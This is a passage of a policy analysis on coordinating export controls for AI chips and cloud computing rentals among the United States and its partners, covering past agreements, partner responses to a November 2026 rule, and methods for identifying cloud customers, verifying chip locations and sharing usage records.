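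Wassenaar has problems as a way to coordinate rules on rented chips, beyond Russia's ability to block new entries. Its founding document says it will not be directed against any state or group of states, which is hard to reconcile with a rule based on whether a customer's parent company is in China. Its lists cover goods, software and technology, so members would first have to agree that a service belongs there. None of the five countries on the American high-risk list is a member. Singapore and Malaysia copy much of the Wassenaar list into their own laws, but they have no vote on it.

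The Wassenaar Arrangement is still useful for its definitions. Engineers from dozens of governments have spent years agreeing on how to describe chips and machines so that customs officers everywhere interpret the descriptions the same way. A smaller group of governments could use those definitions and negotiate the political questions separately.

If governments revived something like CoCom, each country would still have to enforce the rules. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers for making quieter submarine propellers. The machines were exported under false descriptions, and the other members learned of the sales only years later.

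### The chipmaking equipment deal of 2023

The best evidence on how governments negotiate matching rules comes from export controls on chipmaking machines. In October 2022 the United States alone restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. American manufacturers then risked losing orders to ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, while Chinese factories could still get comparable machines. The United States reached an understanding with the Dutch and Japanese governments in January 2023, but none of the three governments published a text.

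Japan began controlling exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for certain lithography and deposition machines on 1 September. Neither law named China. Japan allowed simpler licensing for 42 countries and regions, while exports to other places, including China, needed individual approval. Writing the rules this way let both governments avoid publicly joining an American campaign and left licensing decisions with their own officials.

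The Japanese and Dutch rules matched the American ones well for the newest machines and less well elsewhere. The American rules restricted what US citizens and residents could do for advanced Chinese chip factories, and could require a licence for ordinary parts going to those factories. Japan and the Netherlands mainly controlled listed products. The first Dutch list also left out some older immersion lithography machines, which print circuits through a thin layer of water and can still make fairly advanced chips if the factory repeats the process several times.

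Japan acted about nine and a half months after the United States, and the Netherlands almost eleven. Chinese customers bought heavily in the meantime, and ASML reported that China accounted for 46% of its machine sales in the third quarter of 2023. Stockpiling explains only part of that share, because ASML was also filling older orders and other customers had postponed theirs. But a machine delivered in August 2023 can run for decades. A partner that is late to adopt cloud rules does less lasting damage, because a provider can end a cloud rental when a new law takes effect, though customers can keep any models they trained in the meantime.

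Three days after the Netherlands published its export controls, China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. Many observers read this as a response to both the United States and its partners.

The next stage is the most instructive for cloud rules. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over exports of two of ASML's older models to advanced Chinese factories, so a Dutch machine leaving the Netherlands could need an American licence. In September 2024 the Dutch government put the same models on its own list. The Netherlands gave up some sales but regained its licensing power, and ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington. In December 2024 BIS also issued a new foreign direct product rule that exempted machines from the Netherlands and Japan, but not those from South Korea, Malaysia or Singapore. The Dutch government extended its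 controls again in April 2025, to some measuring and inspection equipment.

American legislators think this is too little. According to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026), a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, the Match Act would make ASML follow the same restrictions as its American competitors, under threat of US sanctions. In Reiners's reading, the bill would end sales of new ASML machines to China, which make up about a fifth of the company's revenue, and stop ASML from servicing machines already there. ABC News described the Senate proposals as also aimed at Japan. Dutch diplomats and the royal family lobbied against the bill, which looked unlikely to pass until the Megaspeed scandal.

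If the bill passes, the president can still decide how strictly to apply it, and Reiners expects Trump's wish for good relations with Xi Jinping to influence that decision. ASML might keep its Chinese business for now and lose it under the next administration, while Beijing could punish the Netherlands at any point. Other governments would also see that cooperating with Washington in 2023 held off further US demands for only three years. A government deciding whether to match the cloud rules therefore has reason to watch what happens to the bill.

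### What governments have signed since 2025

Most of the recent agreements between the United States and its partners mention sensitive technology. Few require anyone to control it.

| Instrument | Bearing on export controls or cloud access | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US–Malaysia trade agreement, October 2025 | Malaysia to align with US export controls and keep its companies from undermining them | Written as duties, but only once in force |
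| Technology memoranda with the UK (September 2025), Japan and South Korea (October 2025) | Cooperation on AI, including its export and protection | No |
| Gulf chip approvals, 2025 | Security and reporting conditions on named companies | On the companies; government promises are political |
| Pax Silica declaration, December 2025 | Trusted technology and secure supply chains | No |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Protection of sensitive technology, through working groups | No immediate restrictions |

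The Malaysian agreement is the strongest on paper. It commits Malaysia to work with the United States on trade in sensitive goods and technologies and to stop its companies from "backfilling", which means supplying what American companies may not. But it was to take effect only after both governments had completed their legal procedures, and its standing became doubtful in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had led Malaysia to negotiate. It also may not cover cloud access, because it refers to goods and technologies, and Malaysian law leaves open whether a rented server counts as either.

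The three technology memoranda set out shared priorities in fields such as AI and quantum computing, but they contain no chip threshold and no test for customers. The United States paused work on the memorandum with Britain within three months of signing it, over trade disputes unrelated to chips, which indicates that governments can easily set such documents aside.

Pax Silica is an American-led grouping concerned with the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Its founding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, affirms a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the grouping has since expanded to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean notes criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States,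 but rates it highly as a forum. Its breadth is useful for discussion but will make it hard for members to agree on a rule there.

A smaller set of members went further on 15 November 2026, the day before BIS filed the remote access rule, by signing the San Francisco Declaration. The declaration reflects a fear that hostile actors would use key technologies to strengthen their armed forces and spy agencies, according to Jiji Press (*Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*, 2026). The ten signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The EU, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Malaysia are not among them. The signatories agreed to treat safeguarding supply chains as a shared endeavour (Deccan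 Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

Signing did not ease American licence requirements for the countries that joined. Singapore joined on Sunday, and on Monday BIS named it as a country with a high risk of diversion. The Emirates and Qatar also signed, and both belong to a country group for which the November rule restored licence requirements. The working groups could still become useful, since they bring together several governments that host or buy large numbers of chips. But if signing doesn't change how a country is treated, its government has little to show companies at home.

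### How partners answered the November rule

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, said the government would work to ensure that legitimate businesses kept "trusted access" to AI infrastructure, and she had raised the matter with the US deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Teo did not say what trusted access would involve, but it could mean removing Singapore from the list of five, a quicker licence for companies that Singapore has vetted, or an authorisation like those in the AI Diffusion Rule.

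Singapore has good reason to want the terms in writing. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had repeatedly delayed listing Singapore and acted only after his department faced criticism. If that is right, politics in Washington influenced the timing of the listing as much as anything Singapore did. Teo also pointed out that about 6,000 American companies operate in the country, so the licence requirement affects American business there too.

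On 18 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data-centre operators should comply with the new US restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The same article put investment in the country's data centres since 2021 at nearly $100 billion, which helps explain why he didn't oppose the restrictions. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rules treat data-centre services to third parties. The second request is central to the rule because those third parties include the Chinese companies that rent Malaysian servers. Malaysiakini added that the government would notify the 117 approved projects once Washington had officially communicated what it wanted.

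Two weeks later the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, sounded firmer. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that he told parliament Malaysia accepted American conditions on American companies but would not agree to similar restrictions on companies from China or elsewhere. In his account, the American condition is that chips US companies produce in Malaysia may be exported only to the United States. He rejected a ban on Chinese companies investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. BIS's remote access rule does not impose such a ban. It concerns who uses chips in data centres, so Anwar's statement was not a refusal of that rule.

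He may have been describing separate trade negotiations, or he may have confused the two. Either way, Malaysia could still pass a law on large rentals to covered customers, though this would be harder if voters came to see it as the restriction their prime minister had promised to refuse.

The clearest sign that Japan might adopt matching rules is its signature on the San Francisco Declaration, which fits its record of working with the United States through Japanese law. But signing the declaration falls short of a commitment to restrict computing rentals in Tokyo.

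The EU has responded more directly to the Match Act than to the cloud rule. Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, defended the bloc's export controls as "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). Even if he is right, the American complaint could stand, because the EU's list of controlled items can still be shorter than Washington's. Effective export controls would also do little about cloud rentals, which EU export law mostly doesn't cover.

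European attitudes hardened in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models after an order from the US Commerce Department, and European customers lost them. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) quoted Virkkunen as saying that Europe "represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk". The European Commission warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in transatlantic quarrels, but Virkkunen and Šefčovič had made the same complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule. Virkkunen concluded that Europe should depend less on foreign technology, which would in time weaken the leverage that makes unilateral rules work.

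### What a mutual-recognition agreement would contain

Under mutual recognition, two governments accept that their different laws achieve the same result, so a company with permission from one doesn't need permission from the other. American export law already has a modest version of this. In September 2024 BIS created a licence exception for items such as quantum computers and certain chipmaking machines. An exporter may send a listed item without an individual licence to a country that has adopted an equivalent control on it, and BIS publishes a table of which countries qualify for which items. The transfer of ASML's older machines from American to Dutch licensing followed the same principle.

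Rentals need more coordination, because each government would have to trust the other's judgement about customers. Suppose the United States and Japan were the first to agree to this, and the Beijing internet company asked a Japanese provider in Tokyo to rent it 1,000 H200 chips. Japan's trade ministry, METI, would review the application under a new Japanese control. If METI refused, the provider could not rent out the chips. If METI approved, the provider would not need an American licence for the service.

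For Washington to accept that, the Japanese control would have to cover the same chips and treat managed platforms, linked data centres and recommender systems in the same way. The wording could differ, since Japan would regulate a service and the United States regulates the use of a chip. Officials could test whether the two controls match by deciding the same twenty sample contracts separately and comparing the results. The United States would also need a matching control at home, because Tokyo could fairly refuse to turn away a customer that a provider in Virginia may still accept. The Remote Access Security Act could supply that control.

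A common customer test is harder politically than technically. Both governments could check where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, but they would also need to agree on which countries to restrict. Few partners will write an American list of arms-embargoed countries into their law. Malaysia, for instance, belongs to the regional association ASEAN with Myanmar, which is on that list. The agreement could define ownership and control in its main text and let each government designate countries by its own procedure. Recognition would then apply only to countries that both governments had designated. Customers from other countries on the American list would still need an American licence, but most of those countries rent few AI chips.

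A joint committee could update the shared threshold every year, and the agreement should specify what happens if the members disagree. Keeping the old threshold would favour the side that prefers it, while an automatic adjustment would push both sides to negotiate. Providers would need notice of a change, and contracts that were lawful when signed should be allowed to continue for a fixed period.

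Partners would adopt matching rules mainly to gain an exemption from duplicate licences. The exemption should cover the American licence for the service and, for Singapore or Malaysia, the licence needed to import chips. A Singaporean provider that followed an equivalent local law would then receive servers as quickly as its American competitor, which is probably the most useful definition of trusted access. Washington might keep a right to object to very large approvals within, say, 20 working days. If it used that right routinely, partners would gain little from changing their laws.

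A withdrawal clause has to cover bad faith and policy changes. If Japan approved every application, BIS should be able to restore its own licensing after notice and talks. Because American policy has changed so often, the clause should also let a partner relax its rule to the same extent whenever the United States relaxes its own, as it did for H200 sales in January 2026. Existing licences should stay valid for a fixed period after a withdrawal, so that a provider doesn't have to empty a data centre because of a diplomatic dispute.

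None of this needs a treaty. BIS could write the exemption into the EAR as a licence exception and have it in force within weeks, though BIS could delete it just as quickly. An exemption in a statute would last longer, but Congress is considering how to compel allies and may be slow to reward them.

Japan and the UK look like the easiest first partners, because each has powers it could adapt for services. Singapore would add far more, because so much Chinese demand runs through South-east Asia, and it is the only government that has publicly asked for terms. The EU would take longest, because its members would have to amend the Dual-Use Regulation or agree unanimously on sanctions, although some could start by using national powers.

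### The sovereignty objection

Many governments object less to the content of the American rule than to the United States having written it. If a Malaysian company rents out its own server in Malaysia to a customer that Malaysian law allows it to serve, these governments think an agency in Washington has no business deciding whether the contract goes ahead. They see a partner that copies the rule as merely adopting a foreign decision. Malaysia has long refused, on the same principle, to recognise sanctions that the UN did not impose.

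Washington can reply that nobody has a right to buy American chips, so a seller may attach conditions and a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. This argument is persuasive for future shipments, but less so for servers that providers bought before November 2026, because the owners did not agree to the new condition when they placed their orders. The argument also depends on buyers having another supplier, and Chinese manufacturers cannot yet meet demand in China.

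Passing a local law is a better response to the American rule than refusing to legislate. If Malaysia writes its own rule, Malaysian officials decide the cases, its courts can overturn their decisions, and its parliament can change the threshold. The Netherlands took this approach with ASML's older machines. If a government refuses to legislate, its providers remain subject to the American rule, and it has no say in how that rule applies to them.

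The reply works only if the two governments want roughly the same thing, and on China they may not. Reiners argues that European governments do not share the US interest in undermining China's AI sector, and that Europe benefits when Chinese models compete with closed American ones. A European government could want to keep rented chips away from Chinese military laboratories but see no reason to stop Alibaba from training a shopping assistant. Such a government would find it easier to sign an agreement limited to military, intelligence and cyber uses, but enforcing that agreement would require knowing what customers are running, which providers often cannot see. BIS avoided this problem by counting chips.

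## Identifying customers and monitoring use across borders

Suppose Japan, Germany and Malaysia agree to add up the computing power the Beijing internet company rents across the three countries. In January 2027 the company rents 88 servers in each country, each with eight H200 chips. It signs the contract itself in Tokyo, its Singaporean subsidiary signs in Frankfurt, and a Malaysian reseller leases 200 servers in Johor and passes 88 of them on to it. The servers in each country provide about 11.1 million TPP, just under the American limit, and the combined total is 33.4 million.

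To find that total, officials have to know that three differently named accounts belong to one corporate group. The provider first establishes who the customer is, records the capacity it has reserved, meters its use and watches for changes. The provider then reports to a regulator, which shares the record with other governments. If the provider files a customer's use under the wrong parent company, that error carries through to the shared record, and precise metering does little to help.

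### From a research proposal to American rules

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed adapting the checks that banks make on their customers. Cloud providers already count chip-hours for billing and can convert them into total operations. Under the proposal, a customer nearing a threshold of about the computation used to train GPT-4 would have to supply company documents and name its directors and owners. The provider would also ask what the chips were for and whether the customer planned to sublet them, and would report any customer that matched a high-risk profile written by the government.

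*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and co-authors, proposed a wider role for cloud providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. It divided customer checks into identity verification, workload classification (identifying the kind of job being run) and compute accounting. Newer research has mostly improved the tools for classifying workloads and accounting for compute.

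American policy has since become stricter than Egan and Heim wanted. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers and suggested restricting only companies on the Entity List. The November 2026 rule applies to large rentals by any covered customer, even one that is not on that list.

| Scheme | Who does the checking | What the government receives | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | A yearly description of the checks, and reports of some large training runs | No final rule |
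| Chip sales to China and Macau, January 2026 | The exporter, with information from the buyer | A list of intended remote users, with the licence application | In force |
| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | American cloud providers | Voluntary reports of suspected misuse | Bill |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Chip suppliers and data-centre operators | Licence applications | In force |

BIS's 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, is the most detailed of these. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that authorized its training reports, but the 2021 order that authorized its customer checks remains in effect. The Commerce Department could therefore still finalize the customer checks, though it has shown no sign of doing so.

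### Finding the ultimate parent

A cloud provider can see the name on the contract, the customer's registration papers, the account used to pay the bills and the IP addresses from which people log in. These records may not show who owns the customer, because one person may hold shares for another under a private agreement that the provider cannot see, and many company registers do not publish who the owners are.

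The answer also depends on what the law requires the provider to ask. The 2024 proposal, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, would have required a provider to identify a foreign customer's beneficial owners before opening an account. These are individuals who own at least 25% of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. If the customer were a Singaporean subsidiary of a listed company in Shenzhen whose largest shareholder holds 15%, nobody would meet the ownership test. The provider might have recorded the names of a few executives but not the location of the parent's headquarters, which is what matters under the November rule.

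The January 2026 rule does require information about parent companies, but for fewer countries. Exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Country Group D:5 includes more countries. A customer with a parent in Myanmar, for example, is covered by the November rule, but the exporter would not have to list it under the January rule. An ally that wants to match American practice has to choose between the two lists of countries.

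The headquarters test is the better model. Chip suppliers already have to apply it to buyers, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A provider that checks a tenant the same way can reuse evidence a supplier has collected for a sale.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, say companies can strengthen these checks with software that searches corporate filings for links to restricted firms. They rate the method as moderately effective. It works well for screening customers before a sale but cannot monitor them continuously afterwards. They also suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business, and noted in August 2026 that cloud providers might do the same if rentals came under the EAR. Large rentals in effect came under the EAR three months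 later. The comparison would catch a furniture importer that orders 700 H200s, but not a front company that describes itself as an AI start-up, so they rate its effectiveness as low.

### Recording the capacity under contract

The amount of computing power a customer rents is what providers know best. The contract states the type and number of chips, the rental dates and usually how the machines are networked. A provider can multiply the number of chips by the total processing performance (TPP) of each without looking at anything the customer does.

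Resellers can keep the final customer out of this record. In the Johor example, the data centre's books list a Malaysian company with 200 servers, and only the reseller knows that a Beijing company is renting 88 of them. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers. Resellers would have had to run equivalent identity checks, and providers would have had to produce a reseller's written procedures within ten days of a request. A provider that knew a reseller had left a fault uncorrected would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. A Malaysian law could put the same duty on data centres in Johor, and it would probably do more to reveal the Beijing company's rental than any technical device.

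A provider might also leave a customer out of its records. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", in which an outside auditor examines the capacity a provider has supplied to its customers. The auditor could start with the number of chips installed and subtract those recorded as rented, idle, under repair or in the provider's own use. If a data centre holds 5,000 chips and its records account for 3,800, the other 1,200 need explaining. Avellar and Grunewald call the method new and rate it as moderately effective. It would need auditors accredited by BIS or a partner government, and no such accreditation system exists.

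The audit also needs a reliable count of installed chips. BIS holds export filings, which show how many chips went to a company over the years but not how many it has today. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from data centres in its Validated End User programme, which approves certain buyers in advance. Its general record-keeping rules do not cover inventories.

### Checking where the chips are

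Location verification can support that count. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains the basic technique. A landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place, sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay means at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it is no more than 300 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

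An operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark, provided that nobody has copied the secret key it answers with. A slow reply is ambiguous, because a congested network can cause the same delay as a distant chip.

Using several landmarks together narrows the area, but not enough for every purpose. Johor is about 25 kilometres from central Singapore, a difference of a quarter of a millisecond, which ordinary network delays can easily exceed. The technique could show that a chip had not gone to China but fail to detect a move from Malaysia to Singapore or the nearby Indonesian islands, for which the November rule may require a licence.

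Avellar and Grunewald rate delay measurements as highly effective and, unlike inspections, not invasive. The measurements would also help detect fake servers, which inspections can miss. In a 2026 American indictment, prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers they had already sent to China. A replica with no chip inside cannot respond to the challenge used in a delay measurement, but chips in a warehouse or on a ship cannot respond either until they are installed.

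Location verification confirms that the chips in a provider's accounts exist and are where the provider reported them. It does not reveal who is using them, so the servers in Johor can pass every location test while the Beijing company runs its models on them. Location verification therefore does not solve the rental problem, though governments have sometimes discussed it as though it would.

### Metering use without reading the customer's work

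Billing records show how many chip-hours a customer used, but not what for. Egan and Heim point out that some providers sell "confidential" computing, designed so that the provider's own staff cannot see the customer's data. Many customers want this for ordinary reasons, such as protecting a model under development that may be their most valuable asset.

The 2024 proposal ran into this difficulty when it required reports on training. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a provider would have had to report when it had "knowledge" that a transaction with a foreign person could result in a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Knowledge included wilful blindness. The industry group i2Coalition objected in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) and asked that providers be allowed to rely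 on customers' own certifications about their models. The request is fair when a provider cannot see what its customers are running, but the customers of most concern are also the most likely to sign a false certificate.

Researchers have therefore looked for signs of training that can be detected without reading code or data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rejects high numerical precision as a sign, because developers now use low-precision numbers to train large models as well as to run them. It describes repeated changes to a model's weights in memory as more promising, because training consists of such changes, but estimates that a way to monitor them might take up to three years to develop.

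Two studies tested other signals. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that software can already collect from chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses physical signals that equipment gives off as it works. Its classifier first decides whether a job involves AI and then whether it is training or running a model. The classifier recognised ordinary training in 94 to 100% of cases. Detection was less reliable when the researchers disguised the training, although a detector hardened against disguise did better. The recordings shown in the paper come from Qwen3-14B, a small model by current standards, so a provider should not assume the same accuracy for a job spread over hundreds of servers.

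These classifiers don't show whether a customer qualifies for the November rule's exemption for recommender systems, because developers train those systems too. A classifier can correctly detect training without distinguishing a program that ranks videos from a language model. To apply the exemption, a provider still has to rely on the customer's declaration, software the customer has agreed to install, or an inspection the customer permits.

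Classification would be more useful if governments set separate limits for training and running models. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as their computational patterns converge. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses 20 ways to govern AI systems in use, found that commercial platforms already offer many of the necessary functions but cover capable, uncooperative customers poorly, and that verification is the main bottleneck. For now, allied governments would do better to base legal duties on reserved capacity, which providers can measure, and use classification to decide which customers to question.

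### Noticing changes

A customer's growth is the easiest change to notice, because the customer has to order more chips, while a change of owner is much harder to notice. If a Chinese company buys a Singaporean start-up, the start-up's name, bank account and staff may all stay the same. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to recheck customers' details periodically and to make customers report new beneficial owners. Providers could also search company filings every quarter, but they would still learn of some acquisitions months late.

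Patterns of use are weaker evidence. A chatbot's traffic usually rises during its users' day and falls at night, while a training run keeps chips busy around the clock. A customer that said it was serving German drivers and then ran every chip at full speed for six weeks would warrant questions, though it might have an innocent explanation, such as processing a backlog of documents in bulk.

Egan and Heim's other warning signs include an unclear source of funds, large data flows to a country of concern, and directors with current ties to research institutions there. These are good reasons to ask for more documents, but a provider that treated each one as proof would turn away many lawful customers, including start-ups whose founders have worked at a Chinese university.

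Under the January 2026 rule, a buyer in China that rents out its chips must not transfer model weights trained on them to an end user that the application did not disclose, unless BIS authorises it. A provider can see 800 gigabytes leaving its network, but on an encrypted bare server it cannot tell whether they are model weights, video files or a backup. Neither the seller nor the Chinese buyer can therefore reliably detect a breach, although BIS can punish one it discovers by other means.

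### Reporting to a regulator

If the Commerce Department had adopted the 2024 proposal, providers would have sent it a yearly certificate describing their checks, with the number of customers, the accounts they had failed to verify and the names of foreign resellers. The certificate would not have listed who rents which chips. Providers would have kept customer records for at least two years after an account closed or the customer last used it. The department would have received reports on large training runs, but it would have had to request other records one case at a time.

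Under the January 2026 rule, the exporter identifies the intended remote users and describes the buyer's screening procedures only when it applies, and the buyer may have different customers a year later. BIS may confirm the information by any method it considers appropriate, but this is harder in China than in Singapore. China's Data Security Law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval.

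Josh Gottheimer's office explained in *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) that current US law generally bars cloud companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, so a provider that reports its suspicions takes a legal risk. The Cloud Security Act would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by customers associated with US adversaries.

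Accounts differ on whether the bill also imposes a duty on providers. John Moolenaar, the other sponsor, said it would require them to verify their users' identity. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) reported that the text requires know-your-customer rules to find out whether certain foreign entities are training models in American data centres. The bill may well combine compulsory checks with optional reports. It faces the same January deadline as the Remote Access Security Act.

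Voluntary reports would give officials leads, but totals drawn from them would mostly reflect how conscientious each provider was, because careful providers would report often and careless ones never. To count a customer's use across borders, governments need every provider above a certain size to report on the same date, even if it has seen nothing suspicious.

### Adding up the three rentals

By the end of March 2027, each provider in the example has an accurate record of the Beijing company's use, but the records do not give a consistent total when combined.

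| | Tokyo | Frankfurt | Johor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name on the account | Beijing company | Singaporean subsidiary | Malaysian reseller |
| Provider's record | 704 H200s reserved | 1.06 million H200-hours billed from January to March | 200 servers leased |
| Direct conversion into TPP | 11.1 million | 7.8 million | 25.3 million |
| Capacity reserved for the Beijing company | 11.1 million | 11.1 million | 11.1 million |

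The Frankfurt figure is too low because the provider bills only for hours of use, and the subsidiary used its chips 70% of the time. Dividing 1.06 million chip-hours by the 2,160 hours in the quarter gives 493 chips instead of 704. The Johor figure is too high because it includes the reseller's other customers. The correct total is 33.4 million TPP, but a regulator would get 18.9 million if it ignored the reseller and 44.3 million if it attributed all the reseller's servers to Beijing.

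Governments need to record both chip-hours and capacity if they want to control large clusters as well as long training runs. Chip-hours alone don't show a cluster's size, because a large cluster can use as many in a month as a small one uses in a quarter.

The start and end dates of each rental also matter. Suppose the company gives up its Tokyo servers on 15 February and rents the same number in Frankfurt the next day. If both countries report the company's highest capacity in the quarter, the total comes to 22.3 million TPP, although the company never held more than 11.1 million. With the dates, a regulator can see that the rentals did not overlap.

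A shared record would therefore need at least the following items.

| Item | Common form | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | An identifier for the company that signs and for its ultimate parent, with the headquarters country | Treating a subsidiary as an unrelated customer |
| Capacity | TPP reserved, using one list of chips | Leaving out chips that only some countries control |
| Use | Chip-hours by chip type | Missing a long run on a modest cluster |
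| Period | Calendar months, with start and end dates in one time zone | Counting a customer that moves twice |
| Place | An identifier for the data centre and for any linked sites | Missing a cluster spread over several buildings |
| Supply chain | A reference to the contract from which a reseller draws its chips | Counting the same servers for the data centre and the reseller |

To identify customers, governments could use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. Its public database lists a company's legal and headquarters addresses and usually its direct and ultimate parents. Officials could use it to link a Singaporean subsidiary to its parent in Beijing in seconds, provided the subsidiary had declared that parent correctly. However, the system counts a company as a parent only if its accounts include the subsidiary, and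 it allows some subsidiaries not to name a parent, so officials would still have to investigate ownership that the database doesn't show.

The reporting floor has to be well below the licensing limit, or the smaller rentals that make up a large total would go unreported. At a tenth of the American limit, providers would report any customer with 76 or more H200s. Monthly reports would be much more useful than yearly ones. If Johor reported only once a year, nobody could calculate the January total until early 2028, and by then the company could have finished its work and left.

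A provider could ask its own regulator before signing a contract instead of waiting for the monthly total. It would send the parent's identifier and the proposed capacity, and the regulator would check a joint register and reply that the rental may proceed or needs a licence. The third provider would then learn of the problem while it could still refuse the contract. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Seferis and Fist, 2025) argues that regulators could detect training split across providers if each provider could classify its own jobs. A register of capacity would catch some of the same cases with much less technology, as long as the parent was identified correctly.

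### What governments may share

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects data about people, such as a director's passport number and home address. The number of chips a company rents is not personal data in itself, so German officials could share the company's identifier and its monthly TPP fairly freely under that law. They could keep the identity documents in Germany unless an investigation required them.

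Direct American demands for the documents are more difficult. The EU regulation recognises a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement, unless another legal ground permits the transfer. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 addresses part of this conflict, and CCIA (2018), a technology trade association, welcomed it as a way to deal with conflicting national laws on cloud data. The Act lets US law enforcement use legal process to obtain data from providers under American jurisdiction, even if the data is abroad, and lets a provider object in certain cases involving foreign customers. But it serves criminal investigations and does not require monthly reports to an export control agency. A Malaysian provider with no American business may also be outside its reach.

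Trade secrets need separate protection. A competitor could use a company's monthly chip use to work out when the company is about to release a model, and a provider's customer list is valuable to other providers. Egan and Heim wanted providers to exchange information about customers that split their work among several providers, but noted that American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Having providers report to governments instead avoids most of the problem. The Frankfurt provider would learn only that its customer needs a licence. It could guess that the customer also rents elsewhere, but not from whom or how much.

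Scrambling the identifiers would not be enough to hide customers' names. Governments could replace each code with a hash, a fixed string calculated from the code, so that records of the same customer would match without showing its name. But the list of Legal Entity Identifiers is public and has only a few million entries, so anyone could calculate the hash of every code on it and find the name behind each record. To prevent this, the governments would have to add a secret key to the calculation or let a body they all trusted do the matching.

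Trust is the harder part for Malaysia, because it would be continually reporting its Chinese customers' business to Washington. It might accept a register that reveals a customer's name only when that customer exceeds the shared limit. Malaysia could also first collect the records for its own use, under the data-centre law it is considering, and decide later what to share.

### How far the comparison with banks holds

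Banks around the world already identify owners, examine risky customers more closely and report suspicious transactions. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments founded in 1989, sets 40 recommendations that members write into their own laws, and 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information through the Egmont Group. Allied governments could copy this arrangement for chips, with common standards, separate national laws and a channel for agencies to share information.

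When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their deposits into smaller ones, and Congress made such "structuring" a crime. A limit on cloud rentals invites customers to split their orders in the same way. Shell companies also remained a problem for banks, and from January 2024 a US rule required many companies to report their owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the register gives cloud providers little help in identifying who owns a US-incorporated customer.

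The comparison with banks is weaker on what each institution can observe. A bank sees the amount, date and recipient of a payment, and the recipient's bank usually has a matching record. A cloud provider sees how much computing a customer uses but often not its purpose, and no second institution receives and records the result. A bank can also freeze money that has not left the account, but a provider cannot do the same with a model that a customer has already downloaded.

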